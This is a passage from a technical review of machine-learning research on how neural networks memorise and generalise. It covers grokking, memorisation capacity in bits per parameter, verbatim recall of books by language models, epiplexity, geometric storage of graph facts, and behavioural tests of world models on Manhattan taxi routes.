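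2-Gen appears abruptly because its two parts, a first head that looks one position back and a second head that searches for matches, are of little use without each other. The loss is therefore almost flat while the network uses 1-Gen, and slight statistical biases in the data get training off this plateau. For example, a random chain is a little more likely than chance to return to the symbol it was at two steps earlier, which gives the first head a weak training signal to look back. Gibson and colleagues trained a simplified transformer on data without this bias. As their theory predicted, attention to the previous symbol then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

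The upper threshold seems to reflect limited capacity. The more chains there are, the longer the network stays with 2-Gen before memorising, and a curve fitted to these times goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the falling share of chains that the network memorises, gives about 5,000. Both are extrapolations, because no finite training run can show that a network would never memorise. In the reduced model, the main bottleneck was the part that turns the task vector into transition probabilities. Removing one of its layers cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

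### Accuracy against complexity

Memorising always gives a lower loss on the training sources, which makes it puzzling that networks generalise at all. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complicated it is. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the ideal memoriser and the ideal generaliser, where the log-odds in favour of the memoriser are

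η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memoriser's advantage in loss on the training sources, and ΔC is its extra complexity. To estimate ΔC, the researchers wrote each predictor as a short program, compressed the program together with any data it needs, and compared the compressed sizes after raising them to a power β. The memoriser's file includes a description of every training source, so it grows with the number of sources.

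Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the generaliser. The first term then grows with every step, and if training goes on long enough the memoriser takes over. Setting η to zero gives the step at which this happens:

N* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

With more sources, ΔC grows. ΔL can also shrink, because a memoriser with many stored sources predicts almost like a generaliser. The exponent is greater than one, so N* grows faster than the number of sources.

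Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on draws from urns, linear regression and a classification task, fitting only α, β and γ to each set of training runs. For urns, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the network's was 0.97. Wider networks memorised more readily, and the fitted β fell as width increased, which is consistent with a weaker penalty on complexity in wider networks.

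The fit is impressive for a model with only three parameters, but it depends partly on how complexity is measured. The compressed size of a Python program does not necessarily reflect how hard the same computation is for a transformer. In three of the classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generaliser's code by five to get a good fit.

Cagnetta and Christensen replace the fitted parameters with a derivation. Their sources are topics, each a fixed set of word probabilities, so the setting is the same as drawing balls from urns. They ask how much training *data* each strategy needs. With D topics, V words and N documents of T words each, the best possible learner's average excess loss over the ideal memoriser is approximately

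D(V − 1) / (2NT)

The numerator is the number of values the learner has to estimate, since each topic has V − 1 free probabilities. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, that number is 15,872. For 10,000 documents of 128 words each, the formula gives an excess of about 0.009 bits per word.

The generaliser only has to learn how to turn word counts into predictions, which takes about V² values (1,024 in the example) however many topics there are. So when there are many topics, the model generalises first, and the time before it specialises grows in proportion to the number of topics. One-layer transformers behaved as predicted on both points, and the predictions used no fitted parameters.

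### Whether there is a fixed diversity threshold

A 2023 study by Raventós and colleagues claimed that above a certain number of training tasks, a transformer only gets closer to the generaliser, however long it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this, and the earlier study measured only the distance to the generaliser. In Wurgaft and colleagues' linear regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network got closer to both the generaliser and the memoriser during training, but it approached the memoriser faster. They conclude that with enough training it would probably end up closer to the memoriser, and that the apparent threshold reflects how far a network gets in a given amount of training.

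These runs ended at 100,000 steps, before any crossover, so the claim rests on a trend. The trend may not continue, because networks trained with a constant learning rate often levelled off before reaching the memoriser. Reducing the learning rate over time brought some of them closer. In the urn setting, this let Wurgaft and colleagues observe crossovers with 256 and 512 urns, in runs of two million and ten million steps, though they came later than the formula predicted.

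Cagnetta and Christensen similarly conclude from their theory that, as the training data grow, generalisation to new sources must give way to specialisation unless something limits the network's size or its training. The upper threshold of Gibson and colleagues reflects such a limit, because a network that can't hold 7,000 transition tables can't switch to using them. A given network may therefore have a permanent threshold, but the data alone don't determine one.

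Some thresholds also depend on the criterion researchers choose. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds separate memorising and generalising phases in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It places the boundary where the test error is six times the training error, and describes this as a rough estimate.

### Grokking

In all these experiments the training sequences are fresh or plentiful. When a network trains repeatedly on a small fixed set, rote memorisation becomes possible, and the order can be reversed. The standard example is division modulo a prime number. Modulo 97, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network receives two numbers and has to predict the token for the answer. It trains on some of the possible pairs, and the researchers test it on the rest.

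*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a run in which a transformer got at least 99% of its training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then rose to a high level after about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The transformer's internal representations changed more gradually than its accuracy.

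Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay as a competition between the timescales of memorisation and generalisation, which they measured separately. They timed memorisation by giving the training inputs random answers, so that no rule could help, and counting the passes through the data until the network had learned 99% of these answers. They timed generalisation by counting the passes until the network solved 99% of the held-out divisions.

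Their small transformers fell into three groups by size. The smallest learned neither the training set nor the rule. Middle-sized ones generalised as soon as they fitted the training set, even when they had enough capacity to memorise it, and only the larger ones grokked. Memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the training set would fill:

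memorisation time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f) passes

A network takes about 3,100 passes to memorise a training set that fills half its capacity, and about 21 to memorise one that fills a twentieth. Larger networks therefore memorise the same set much faster. They also generalise faster, but by a smaller margin, so once networks are large enough, they memorise the set first and generalise after a delay.

Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which grokking became consistent. But grokking typically began in networks about a third smaller than those at the crossing point. Song and Ye also acknowledge that their measure of generalisation time is imperfect, because the network may be memorising as well.

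The theory predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently beyond a prime of about 168, because larger primes give larger training sets, which take longer to memorise. None did at 193, 197 or 199. There were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, all within the prediction's margin of error of 149 to 193. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, also found that the amount of training data was important in 384 configurations of plain feedforward networks. Doubling the training data made generalisation come about four times sooner, while doubling the width sped it up by only about 1.2 times.

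Not everyone accepts that grokking requires memorisation. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces a long gap between training and test error that suddenly closes, in a network with no memorising solution. On this view, the network has learned some components of the task and is stuck on others, which can look like memorisation. The paper suggests that the word "grokking" may cover several phenomena. Song and Ye's timing results don't rule out partial learning, since they show that memorisation speed predicts the delay, not that the network holds a table of answers during it.

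It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models, whose training data are far more varied. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study of large models identified grokking from the training loss, without held-out examples. It instead tests for delayed generalisation using pairs of sentences that differ in a point of grammar.

### Rules first, copies later

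Memorisation, in the strict sense of copying training examples, can also come after a network learns the underlying rule. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained networks to generate images of 36 black or white pixels. The pixels formed groups of equal size, and each group had to contain an even number of black pixels. They recorded when 90% of the generated images obeyed this rule and when 10% were exact copies of training images. With groups of three, about 16.8 million images obey the rule, so a network trained on 4,096 of them would almost never produce a copy by chance.

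Most of these networks were diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise and don't predict a next step. They learned the rule first and began copying much later. Each additional pixel per group increased the number of training steps needed to learn the rule about tenfold, from roughly 1,000 for groups of two to 100,000 for groups of four. The number of steps before copying began hardly depended on the rule, but it rose almost in proportion to the number of training images. With groups of six, networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images began copying before they could learn the rule and never learned it, while those trained on 4,096 or more did.

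Wang and colleagues also trained next-token transformers on the same images, one pixel at a time. The order was the same, but copying began much earlier. Using fitted formulas, they estimated that with 4,096 training images it began at about 6,700 steps, compared with about 460,000 for a diffusion model of matching size. Within a few thousand more steps, nearly everything the next-token network generated was a copy.

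When the network learned the rule, its loss fell at the last pixel of each group, the only one that the rule determines. When it began to copy, its loss on training images fell below its loss on new valid images at every position after about the eleventh. By that position, only a few training images share the same beginning, so a network that has stored them can narrow down what comes next, much as a lookup table would.

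Learning the rule may have involved storing a small table of patterns. A group of three pixels has only four valid patterns, and a network that stored those four could combine them into millions of new images. When Wang and colleagues examined groups of up to twelve pixels, they found that most of the valid ones their diffusion models generated had occurred in the training data, so the new images were mainly new combinations of familiar groups. As with the six-entry table for the Zero-One-Random process, storing local patterns was enough to follow the rule.

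With enough training, the network here ends up copying its training images, whereas in grokking it ends up using the rule. Training loss may explain the difference. For division, the rule gives the same answers on the training set as a memorised list, so a network can drop the list without increasing its training loss. Song and Ye cite earlier work in which the rule also needs smaller weights, which many training procedures favour. For the images, with groups of three, 2²⁴ images are valid, so a network that uses only the rule has 24 bits of uncertainty per image. A network that has stored all 4,096 training images has only 12 bits. Training on the same images for long enough therefore favours copying, just as training on a limited number of Markov chains favours storing their tables.

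## Measuring stored sequences, and the geometry of memorised facts

In the pixel experiment, storing the training images cut a network's uncertainty about each one from 24 bits to 12. The 12-bit difference is the information the network stored about that particular image beyond the rule. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) bases a general measure of memorisation on this kind of difference.

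### Memorisation in bits

The measure is based on compression. If a network gives a passage the probability p, a standard method called arithmetic coding can encode the passage in about −log₂ p bits for a recipient who has the same network, so better predictions give a shorter code. But a short code alone doesn't show that the network memorised anything. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text with a request for 2 to the power of 100, followed by the 31-digit answer. A network that can do arithmetic could predict the answer without having trained on that text.

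They therefore compare the trained network with a reference model that stands in for the process behind the data:

unintended memorisation = (bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with both models)

When both models are available, the code uses whichever gives the passage the higher probability. The paper calls information about a particular dataset "unintended memorisation". The rest of what the network holds about the passage is information about the process that produces such passages, and the paper calls this "generalisation".

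Suppose a passage has 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without a model, each token takes 11 bits to encode, so the passage takes 550. A good general model of the language might give each token a probability of 1/8, which takes 3 bits per token, or 150 in total. With a network that trained on the passage and gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole passage takes fewer than 8 bits. This saves about 542 bits, of which 400 come from general regularities of the language and 142 are specific to the passage.

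The split between memorisation and generalisation depends on the reference model. Nobody knows the true process behind written text, so for text the researchers used reference models trained on much more data. With a weaker reference model, some general regularities would count as memorisation.

### How much a network can hold

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues ruled out generalisation by generating strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. No rule helps predict such strings, so encoding one without the network takes exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Any reduction below 704 bits when the network is used to encode the string is due to memorisation.

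Small transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, each trained for a million steps on a set of strings, stored small sets completely. With larger sets, the total number of bits stored reached a ceiling and didn't rise further as more strings were added. The ceiling rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

One of the networks had 6.86 million parameters and a ceiling of 25.1 million bits:

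25,100,000 / 6,860,000 ≈ 3.7 bits per parameter

25,100,000 / 704 ≈ 35,700 strings

That is about 2.3 million random tokens, or one token for every three parameters. Each parameter was a 16-bit number, so the network used less than a quarter of its bits for storage. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The same arithmetic suggests that a large language model can hold only a small fraction of its training text word for word. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens could store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. The 3.6-bit figure comes from small networks and random strings, so applying it here is a large extrapolation, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were a hundred times too low.

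### Why estimates of capacity differ

Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from a different method, quantisation, that stores the parameters at lower precision. Song and Ye adapted the random-data test to the small transformers in their grokking experiments and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their networks had a somewhat different design and had to store one arbitrary answer for each pair of numbers instead of long strings.

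All these figures are best read as lower bounds, because training may not find the parameters that store the most. The length of training matters too. One of Morris and colleagues' networks stored about 3.6 million bits on most dataset sizes but only 1.98 million on a set of eight million strings. They expected the lower figure to keep rising with more training.

The scoring rule can also miss learning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra parameters that researchers train while keeping the original model fixed. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter. But a training string counts as memorised only once its code is shorter than 704 bits. On a smaller model with the largest dataset, training cut the code for *unseen* random strings from 1,068 bits to about 840, because the adapter learned the overall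 statistics of random tokens. No training string's code fell below 704 bits in the time allowed, so the measured memorisation was zero.

### When the data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. Memorisation, measured against a stronger reference model, first rose and then fell as the training set grew. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent.

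One explanation they offer is that a network with no room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalisation. But a full memory can't be the only cause, since some of Song and Ye's transformers generalised immediately, while they still had spare capacity.

The researchers also gave each network the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it completed the rest exactly. Networks trained on a very small set completed every training sequence. For networks trained on the largest sets, the success rate on training sequences settled at almost exactly the rate for sequences they had not trained on. Those successes therefore came from generalisation, even though the output matched the training data word for word.

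In some cases the opposite happened, and a network completed no training sequences even though its loss distinguished them from new ones with a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. The network therefore held information about the training sequences that did not appear in its completions.

### Verbatim text in released models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of the models had trained on. For overlapping passages throughout each book, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly, given the 50 before them. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict because the model has to give each token a probability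 of about 87% on average.

The control was the same test on books published after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations fell at least twelve orders of magnitude short of the threshold, so chance can't explain the positive results.

Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But it had memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost completely. The contrast between the first *Harry Potter* book and *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, is just as large:

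| Model | *Harry Potter*: share covered by passages with probability of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*: at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*: at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

An average rate is therefore weak evidence about any particular book. Cooper and colleagues suspected that popular books would be easier to memorise because other sources repeat the books' text, and they chose half of their sample with this in mind.

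Their test supplies the words that come just before each passage. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, also measured how often models reproduce training text when the prompt contains none. They used three models with public training data and checked every output against all of that data. The largest model, OLMo 3 32B, had about 6 trillion tokens of it.

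Short matches are common by chance. Even the researchers' test sentences, which were not in the training data, shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. The researchers therefore counted outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens. Such a match appeared in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and in 9.0% to 13.6% when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the share ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, but most of the matching text was boilerplate such as software licences, code and templates, which tends to occur many times in the training data.

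The training loss also affects how much a model can recite. The Apertus models were trained with a "Goldfish Loss", which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model never trains on a complete passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorisation of books inserted into the training data, even after 128 repetitions.

### What a match shows

A model's output can match its training data even if the model has not memorised that text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared models with earlier versions that had not yet trained on a certain collection of code. On one set of Python functions, OLMo 3 32B produced a nearly verbatim copy in 1.6% of cases. The earlier version did so in 1.2%, either because it had trained on similar code elsewhere or because the code was predictable.

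Memorisation can also occur without a textual match. Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent run each original function and the model's version on the same inputs, usually ten, and compare the results. For between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions, the model's version looked different from the original but behaved the same, while the earlier model's version behaved differently. In one example, the model had rewritten the code but kept the original's hard-coded logic. A search for copied text missed over 90% of the functions that the execution test flagged.

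*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) similarly holds that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but that a failed attempt doesn't show that the text is absent. It cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

A recited passage shows that this passage is in a language model's parameters, but not what the rest of the parameters hold. It therefore doesn't establish that language models are giant copying machines, as plaintiffs in copyright lawsuits call them, according to Cooper and colleagues. The capacity estimate implies that most of the training text can't be in the parameters verbatim. The models' outputs are also mostly not long copies. In Barmina and colleagues' tests, the longest run that an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the output followed ordinary sentences. A store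 of long passages would not explain such output, though local statistics might explain some of it.

### Epiplexity

Instead of counting what a network memorised, one could try to count the structure that a learner can extract. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for this. Imagine sending someone a dataset in two parts: first a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, then the data themselves, encoded with those probabilities. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, take the one that makes the total shortest:

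total = (length of the program) + (expected length of the encoded data)

The first term is the epiplexity of the data. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable for a learner with that much computation.

For random strings, a tiny program that treats all strings as equally likely is enough, so the second term accounts for almost all of the length. For a simple repeating pattern, both terms are small. The time limit matters for pseudorandom numbers, which a short program can generate from a short seed. A learner with unlimited computation could find the seed, but any practical learner would be unable to tell the numbers from random ones.

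A passage that occurs once adds nothing to epiplexity if it can't be predicted from the rest of the data, because storing it in the program takes as many bits as it saves. But a licence text that occurs a thousand times is worth storing, so epiplexity can include memorised text even though it leaves out noise.

Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. The simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens and then stays level, the estimate is a million bits. The estimate isn't rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds needn't be a bound on anything. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of that length would run within the time limit.

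In the rigorous version, a "student" network trains on data generated by a "teacher" network. At each step, the researchers count the bits needed to specify the new data to someone who already has the current student. Together, these bits are enough to rebuild the final student. This version takes two to ten times as long as the less rigorous one and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two versions tend to rank similar datasets the same way.

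Some of the clearest results come from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, which produces regular patterns, they learned quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss didn't fall, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the networks kept improving slowly, which gave high epiplexity.

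All three rules are equally short, so epiplexity doesn't measure the size of the process that generated the data. It can even fall as a learner gets closer to that process. In another experiment with rule 54, a network that could work through the intermediate steps did worse with little computation than one that predicted the result directly. With enough computation, it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, and the estimated epiplexity dropped.

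The order of the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. The board-first order had higher epiplexity, perhaps because the network had to infer how the position arose. After further training, the board-first networks did as well as the moves-first networks on chess puzzles and were better at judging which side was ahead.

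Epiplexity is a property of data and a computing budget, not of a particular network. The rigorous method gives a number of bits that is enough to describe the student it trains, but it doesn't show what those bits encode, or whether they form a rule or a long list of recurring facts. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task.

### Memorising a graph one edge at a time

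Counting bits doesn't show how a network arranges what it has stored. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this using facts that a network can only memorise, in this case the connections of a graph. The graphs were stars with equal arms, like those on which Hu and colleagues' standard transformers had failed. Each input in Hu and colleagues' task listed the connections of a new graph, whereas in the 2026 study the network had to store one large, fixed graph in its parameters.

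In most of the training examples needed for this, the network received one node and had to predict a neighbour. For large graphs, it had to train on each connection, or edge, in both directions. In other examples, which covered 75% of the arms, it received the node at the end of an arm and had to predict the path to it from the centre. For the remaining arms, it trained only on the separate edges and never on a complete path.

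Transformers predicted the first node of the path, again the hard part, on those held-out arms with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They still succeeded when the training loss counted only the first node. Mamba, a sequence model with a different design, also succeeded.

### Two ways to store an edge

This success is surprising if the network stores edges in a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call that kind of storage associative memory. In its simplest form, the score that node v receives as a neighbour of node u is

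score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ **W** Φ(v)

Here Φ(u) is the embedding of u, the vector that the network assigns to that node. The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly at right angles to one another, so they contain no information about the graph. The matrix **W** stores the edges, and only pairs that occurred together get a high score.

With such a table, finding the first node of an eight-step path means looking up the end node's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on along the arm. Gradient descent has trouble learning such a chain if only the final answer counts, because getting part of the chain right doesn't lower the loss. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the difficulty should grow exponentially with the length of the path. Related results support this intuition, but it hasn't been proved for their networks. When they forced the networks to rely on a table by fixing the embeddings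 at their initial values, path-finding did fail.

In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the edges. In the simplest form,

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

If all the nodes on one arm have similar embeddings, the network can find the first node in a single step by choosing the centre's neighbour whose embedding is closest to the goal's. In the trained networks, each end node's embedding was indeed closer to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms, although the two had never occurred together as an edge.

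### Explanations that don't work

This layout also appeared in networks trained only on edges, so examples of paths weren't needed to produce it. These networks couldn't use it to find paths until they were trained further on the first nodes of some paths. They then found the other paths with high accuracy.

Lack of room for a table doesn't explain the result either. On small graphs, the same networks could memorise every edge with their embeddings frozen, which left a table as the only option. The table is also easier to learn. In wide networks on a small star graph, it formed after two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred.

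The geometry is also not much more compact than a table, which needs at most twice as many bits for graphs with about as many edges as nodes. A measurement like Morris and colleagues' would therefore hardly distinguish the two, since the network has memorised the same edges in both cases.

### Where the distances come from

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a partial explanation in a simpler two-layer network that can't hold an ordinary lookup table. Its embeddings settled on a few leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. The matrix has a 1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge, and its diagonal holds the negative of each node's number of neighbours. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per node, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix.

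For a chain of four nodes, the leading eigenvector gives every node the same value, so it can't distinguish them. The next gives them the values 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, which put the nodes in the right order. With these values as embeddings, the first node's scores with the second, third and fourth are 0.18, −0.18 and −0.43. The score falls with distance, although the data contain only neighbouring pairs.

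The two-layer network settled on these few directions even when it had room for many more and no penalty on large weights. Transformers learned a similar but less orderly layout, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect is a mixture of geometry and table. The researchers can't yet explain why deeper networks tend to learn the geometry when a table would also work.

The geometry can also be hard to see. In some networks, neighbouring nodes ended up far apart and nodes two steps away ended up close together. This zigzag still encodes the graph, but someone looking at a simple plot of distances could conclude that the network had learned no map.

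### Memorised but not rote

No rule determines the edges of these graphs, so the network can't infer a missing edge from the others and has to memorise every one. An orderly geometry can therefore arise even when the network has memorised all its training facts. The same may be true of Llama-2's geography, since a model could memorise many separate statements about which places are near each other and end up with something like a map.

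Memorised facts can also be stored in forms other than a table. The stored edges helped these networks with paths that never occurred in training, which rote memorisation could not have done. The effect doesn't depend on a long prediction horizon, since each edge example required predicting only an immediate neighbour. In Ratzon and Barak's corridor, by contrast, short horizons left the activations disorganised, so the effect of one-step training seems to depend on the network and the task.

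Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect geometric storage to be less precise than a lookup table, to produce false associations between nearby items, and to make it harder to change one fact without disturbing others. Their evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from artificial graphs, and they note that results on similar tasks in natural language have been mixed. They consider the lookup table a sufficient account of how models store unrelated facts.

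## Tests of behaviour: coherent states and transfer to new tasks

Researchers can also test a network using only its outputs. If the network predicts by tracking the state of a process, its predictions should agree with one another in ways researchers can check. Such tests have produced some of the best-known evidence against world models in predictive networks, though later work has changed how some of that evidence should be interpreted.

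### Same state, same continuations

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, propose two measures for processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Both are based on which continuations a network allows after a given history. A network allows a continuation if it gives every symbol in the continuation a probability above a threshold (1% in the main tests).

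The first measure, compression, uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state. In the Zero-One-Random process, 010 and 011 end in the same phase, so after either string the next symbols must be 0, then 1, then a random bit. A network should therefore allow the same continuations after both. To test a pair, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one history and checked whether it also allowed them after the other. The network failed the pair if it disallowed any of them.

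The second measure, distinction, uses histories that lead to different states. A test of the next symbol can't separate 01 from 10, but 00 can follow 01 and can't follow 10. Vafa and colleagues collect the shortest continuations that are possible after one history and impossible after the other, and compute two scores:

recall = (true distinguishing continuations that the network also separates) / (all true distinguishing continuations)

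precision = (the network's distinguishing continuations that are correct) / (all the network's distinguishing continuations)

Both measures are necessary. A predictor that always gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each allows every continuation after every history, so its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is zero.

Such a predictor can also do well on the usual test, which checks whether the most probable next symbol is legal. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a predictor that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. A predictor that is exactly right about the next symbol after every history is also right about all continuations, but one that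 is nearly always right may not be.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "south-west". Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

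All three networks looked excellent on the usual tests. Their most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could decode the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy. When the network trained on shortest paths planned routes between new pairs of places, 97% of them were the true shortest path. The new measures gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
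|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

In the detour test, a program replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns that still left a route to the destination. Replacing 1% of turns cut the first network's success rate from 99% to 69%.

The scores for the first two networks may partly reflect how they were tested. The test histories were random walks, which look nothing like shortest paths, so the networks had little relevant training. The measures also test which turns a network treats as legal, while training on shortest paths teaches it which turns are likely. Even with a perfect map, it should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because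 the network only had to continue from wherever the detour left it.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the two networks from the original Othello experiment. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Part of this gap may be legitimate, because a championship game's history gives clues to the players' skill, so the best forecast may differ after two openings that reach the same board. But when random legal moves replaced 10% of the championship network's moves, only 5% of its games stayed legal.

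Compression is also a strict score, since all 30 continuations have to match. If mismatches were independent, a network that allowed about 98% of individual continuations would score only 0.50. But Vafa and colleagues found that the number of samples made little difference, so the mismatches probably cluster in particular pairs. Independent errors may matter more in their test of chatbots on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, which here required matching answers to five questions after two equivalent sets of clues. A model that answered each question correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 0.23.

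### The implied street map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program starts with only the intersections and draws each real street that a route follows. When a move is impossible, the program adds a false street to whichever nearby intersection lets the route continue longest. In the resulting map, some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels and others would have needed flyovers.

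To test whether a few errors could produce such a tangled map even if the network had learned a correct one, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, at the network's error rate. From these routes, the program drew a map much closer to the real one, so the researchers concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

The control imitates random errors, but a network can also make systematic ones. If its activations represent the taxi as being at the wrong intersection, it may predict a move that would be legal there but is impossible at the taxi's real position. Such errors could produce a tangled drawing even if every street in the network's own map were correct.

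Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network and found that this was largely what happened. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over visits to it and subtracted the overall average. They could identify the current intersection by comparing activations with these vectors, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

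They then changed the taxi's position as represented inside the network. With the taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its current intersection and added the vector for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network's next move was the one that leads from the new intersection to the destination. This never happened without an edit, and it happened 8% of the time with vectors for random intersections.

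The network also represented the streets, though less completely. When the researchers added an intersection's vector and gave the network a move, the vector of the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets. Guessing would almost never succeed, since there were 4,516 candidates.

### How a correct map produces illegal moves

The vectors for thousands of intersections share a small part of the residual stream, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the signal for the true position is weak, the vector for another intersection can become the most active. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. But when the two intersections have different legal moves, the network may predict an illegal one.

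The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states made up only 0.1% of the states in rides like those used for training, compared with 5.4% in the rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated between distant places. They accounted for 57% of the impossible moves.

The compression failures had a similar source. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations identified the correct shared intersection after both histories, so the failures arose later, along the continuations. Moving the destination farther away with the histories unchanged cut compression from 0.983 to 0.167.

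Adding the correct intersection's vector after every move raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success under detours from 63% to 72%. Poor tracking of position explains part of the failure, but many pairs still failed even when the correct position was supplied.

The position was decodable almost all the time, so a probe's average accuracy didn't reveal the rare conditions, found by the behavioural tests, in which the network couldn't use its map reliably. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) searches for such conditions in chess by constructing legal games that make a network predict an illegal move.

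But the failures alone could not show whether the map or the tracking was at fault. The networks trained on shortest paths did badly on the same tests, and their internal representations were also poor. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the current intersection with 90% accuracy for only 13% of intersections in one of these networks and 17% in the other.

### Changing the training objective

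Several groups have tried to get more coherent behaviour by changing what the network has to predict. Teoh and colleagues tested their method, which also trains the network to predict its own final vector at the next step, on the random-walk routes. They made six passes through the data, compared with one in the original study.

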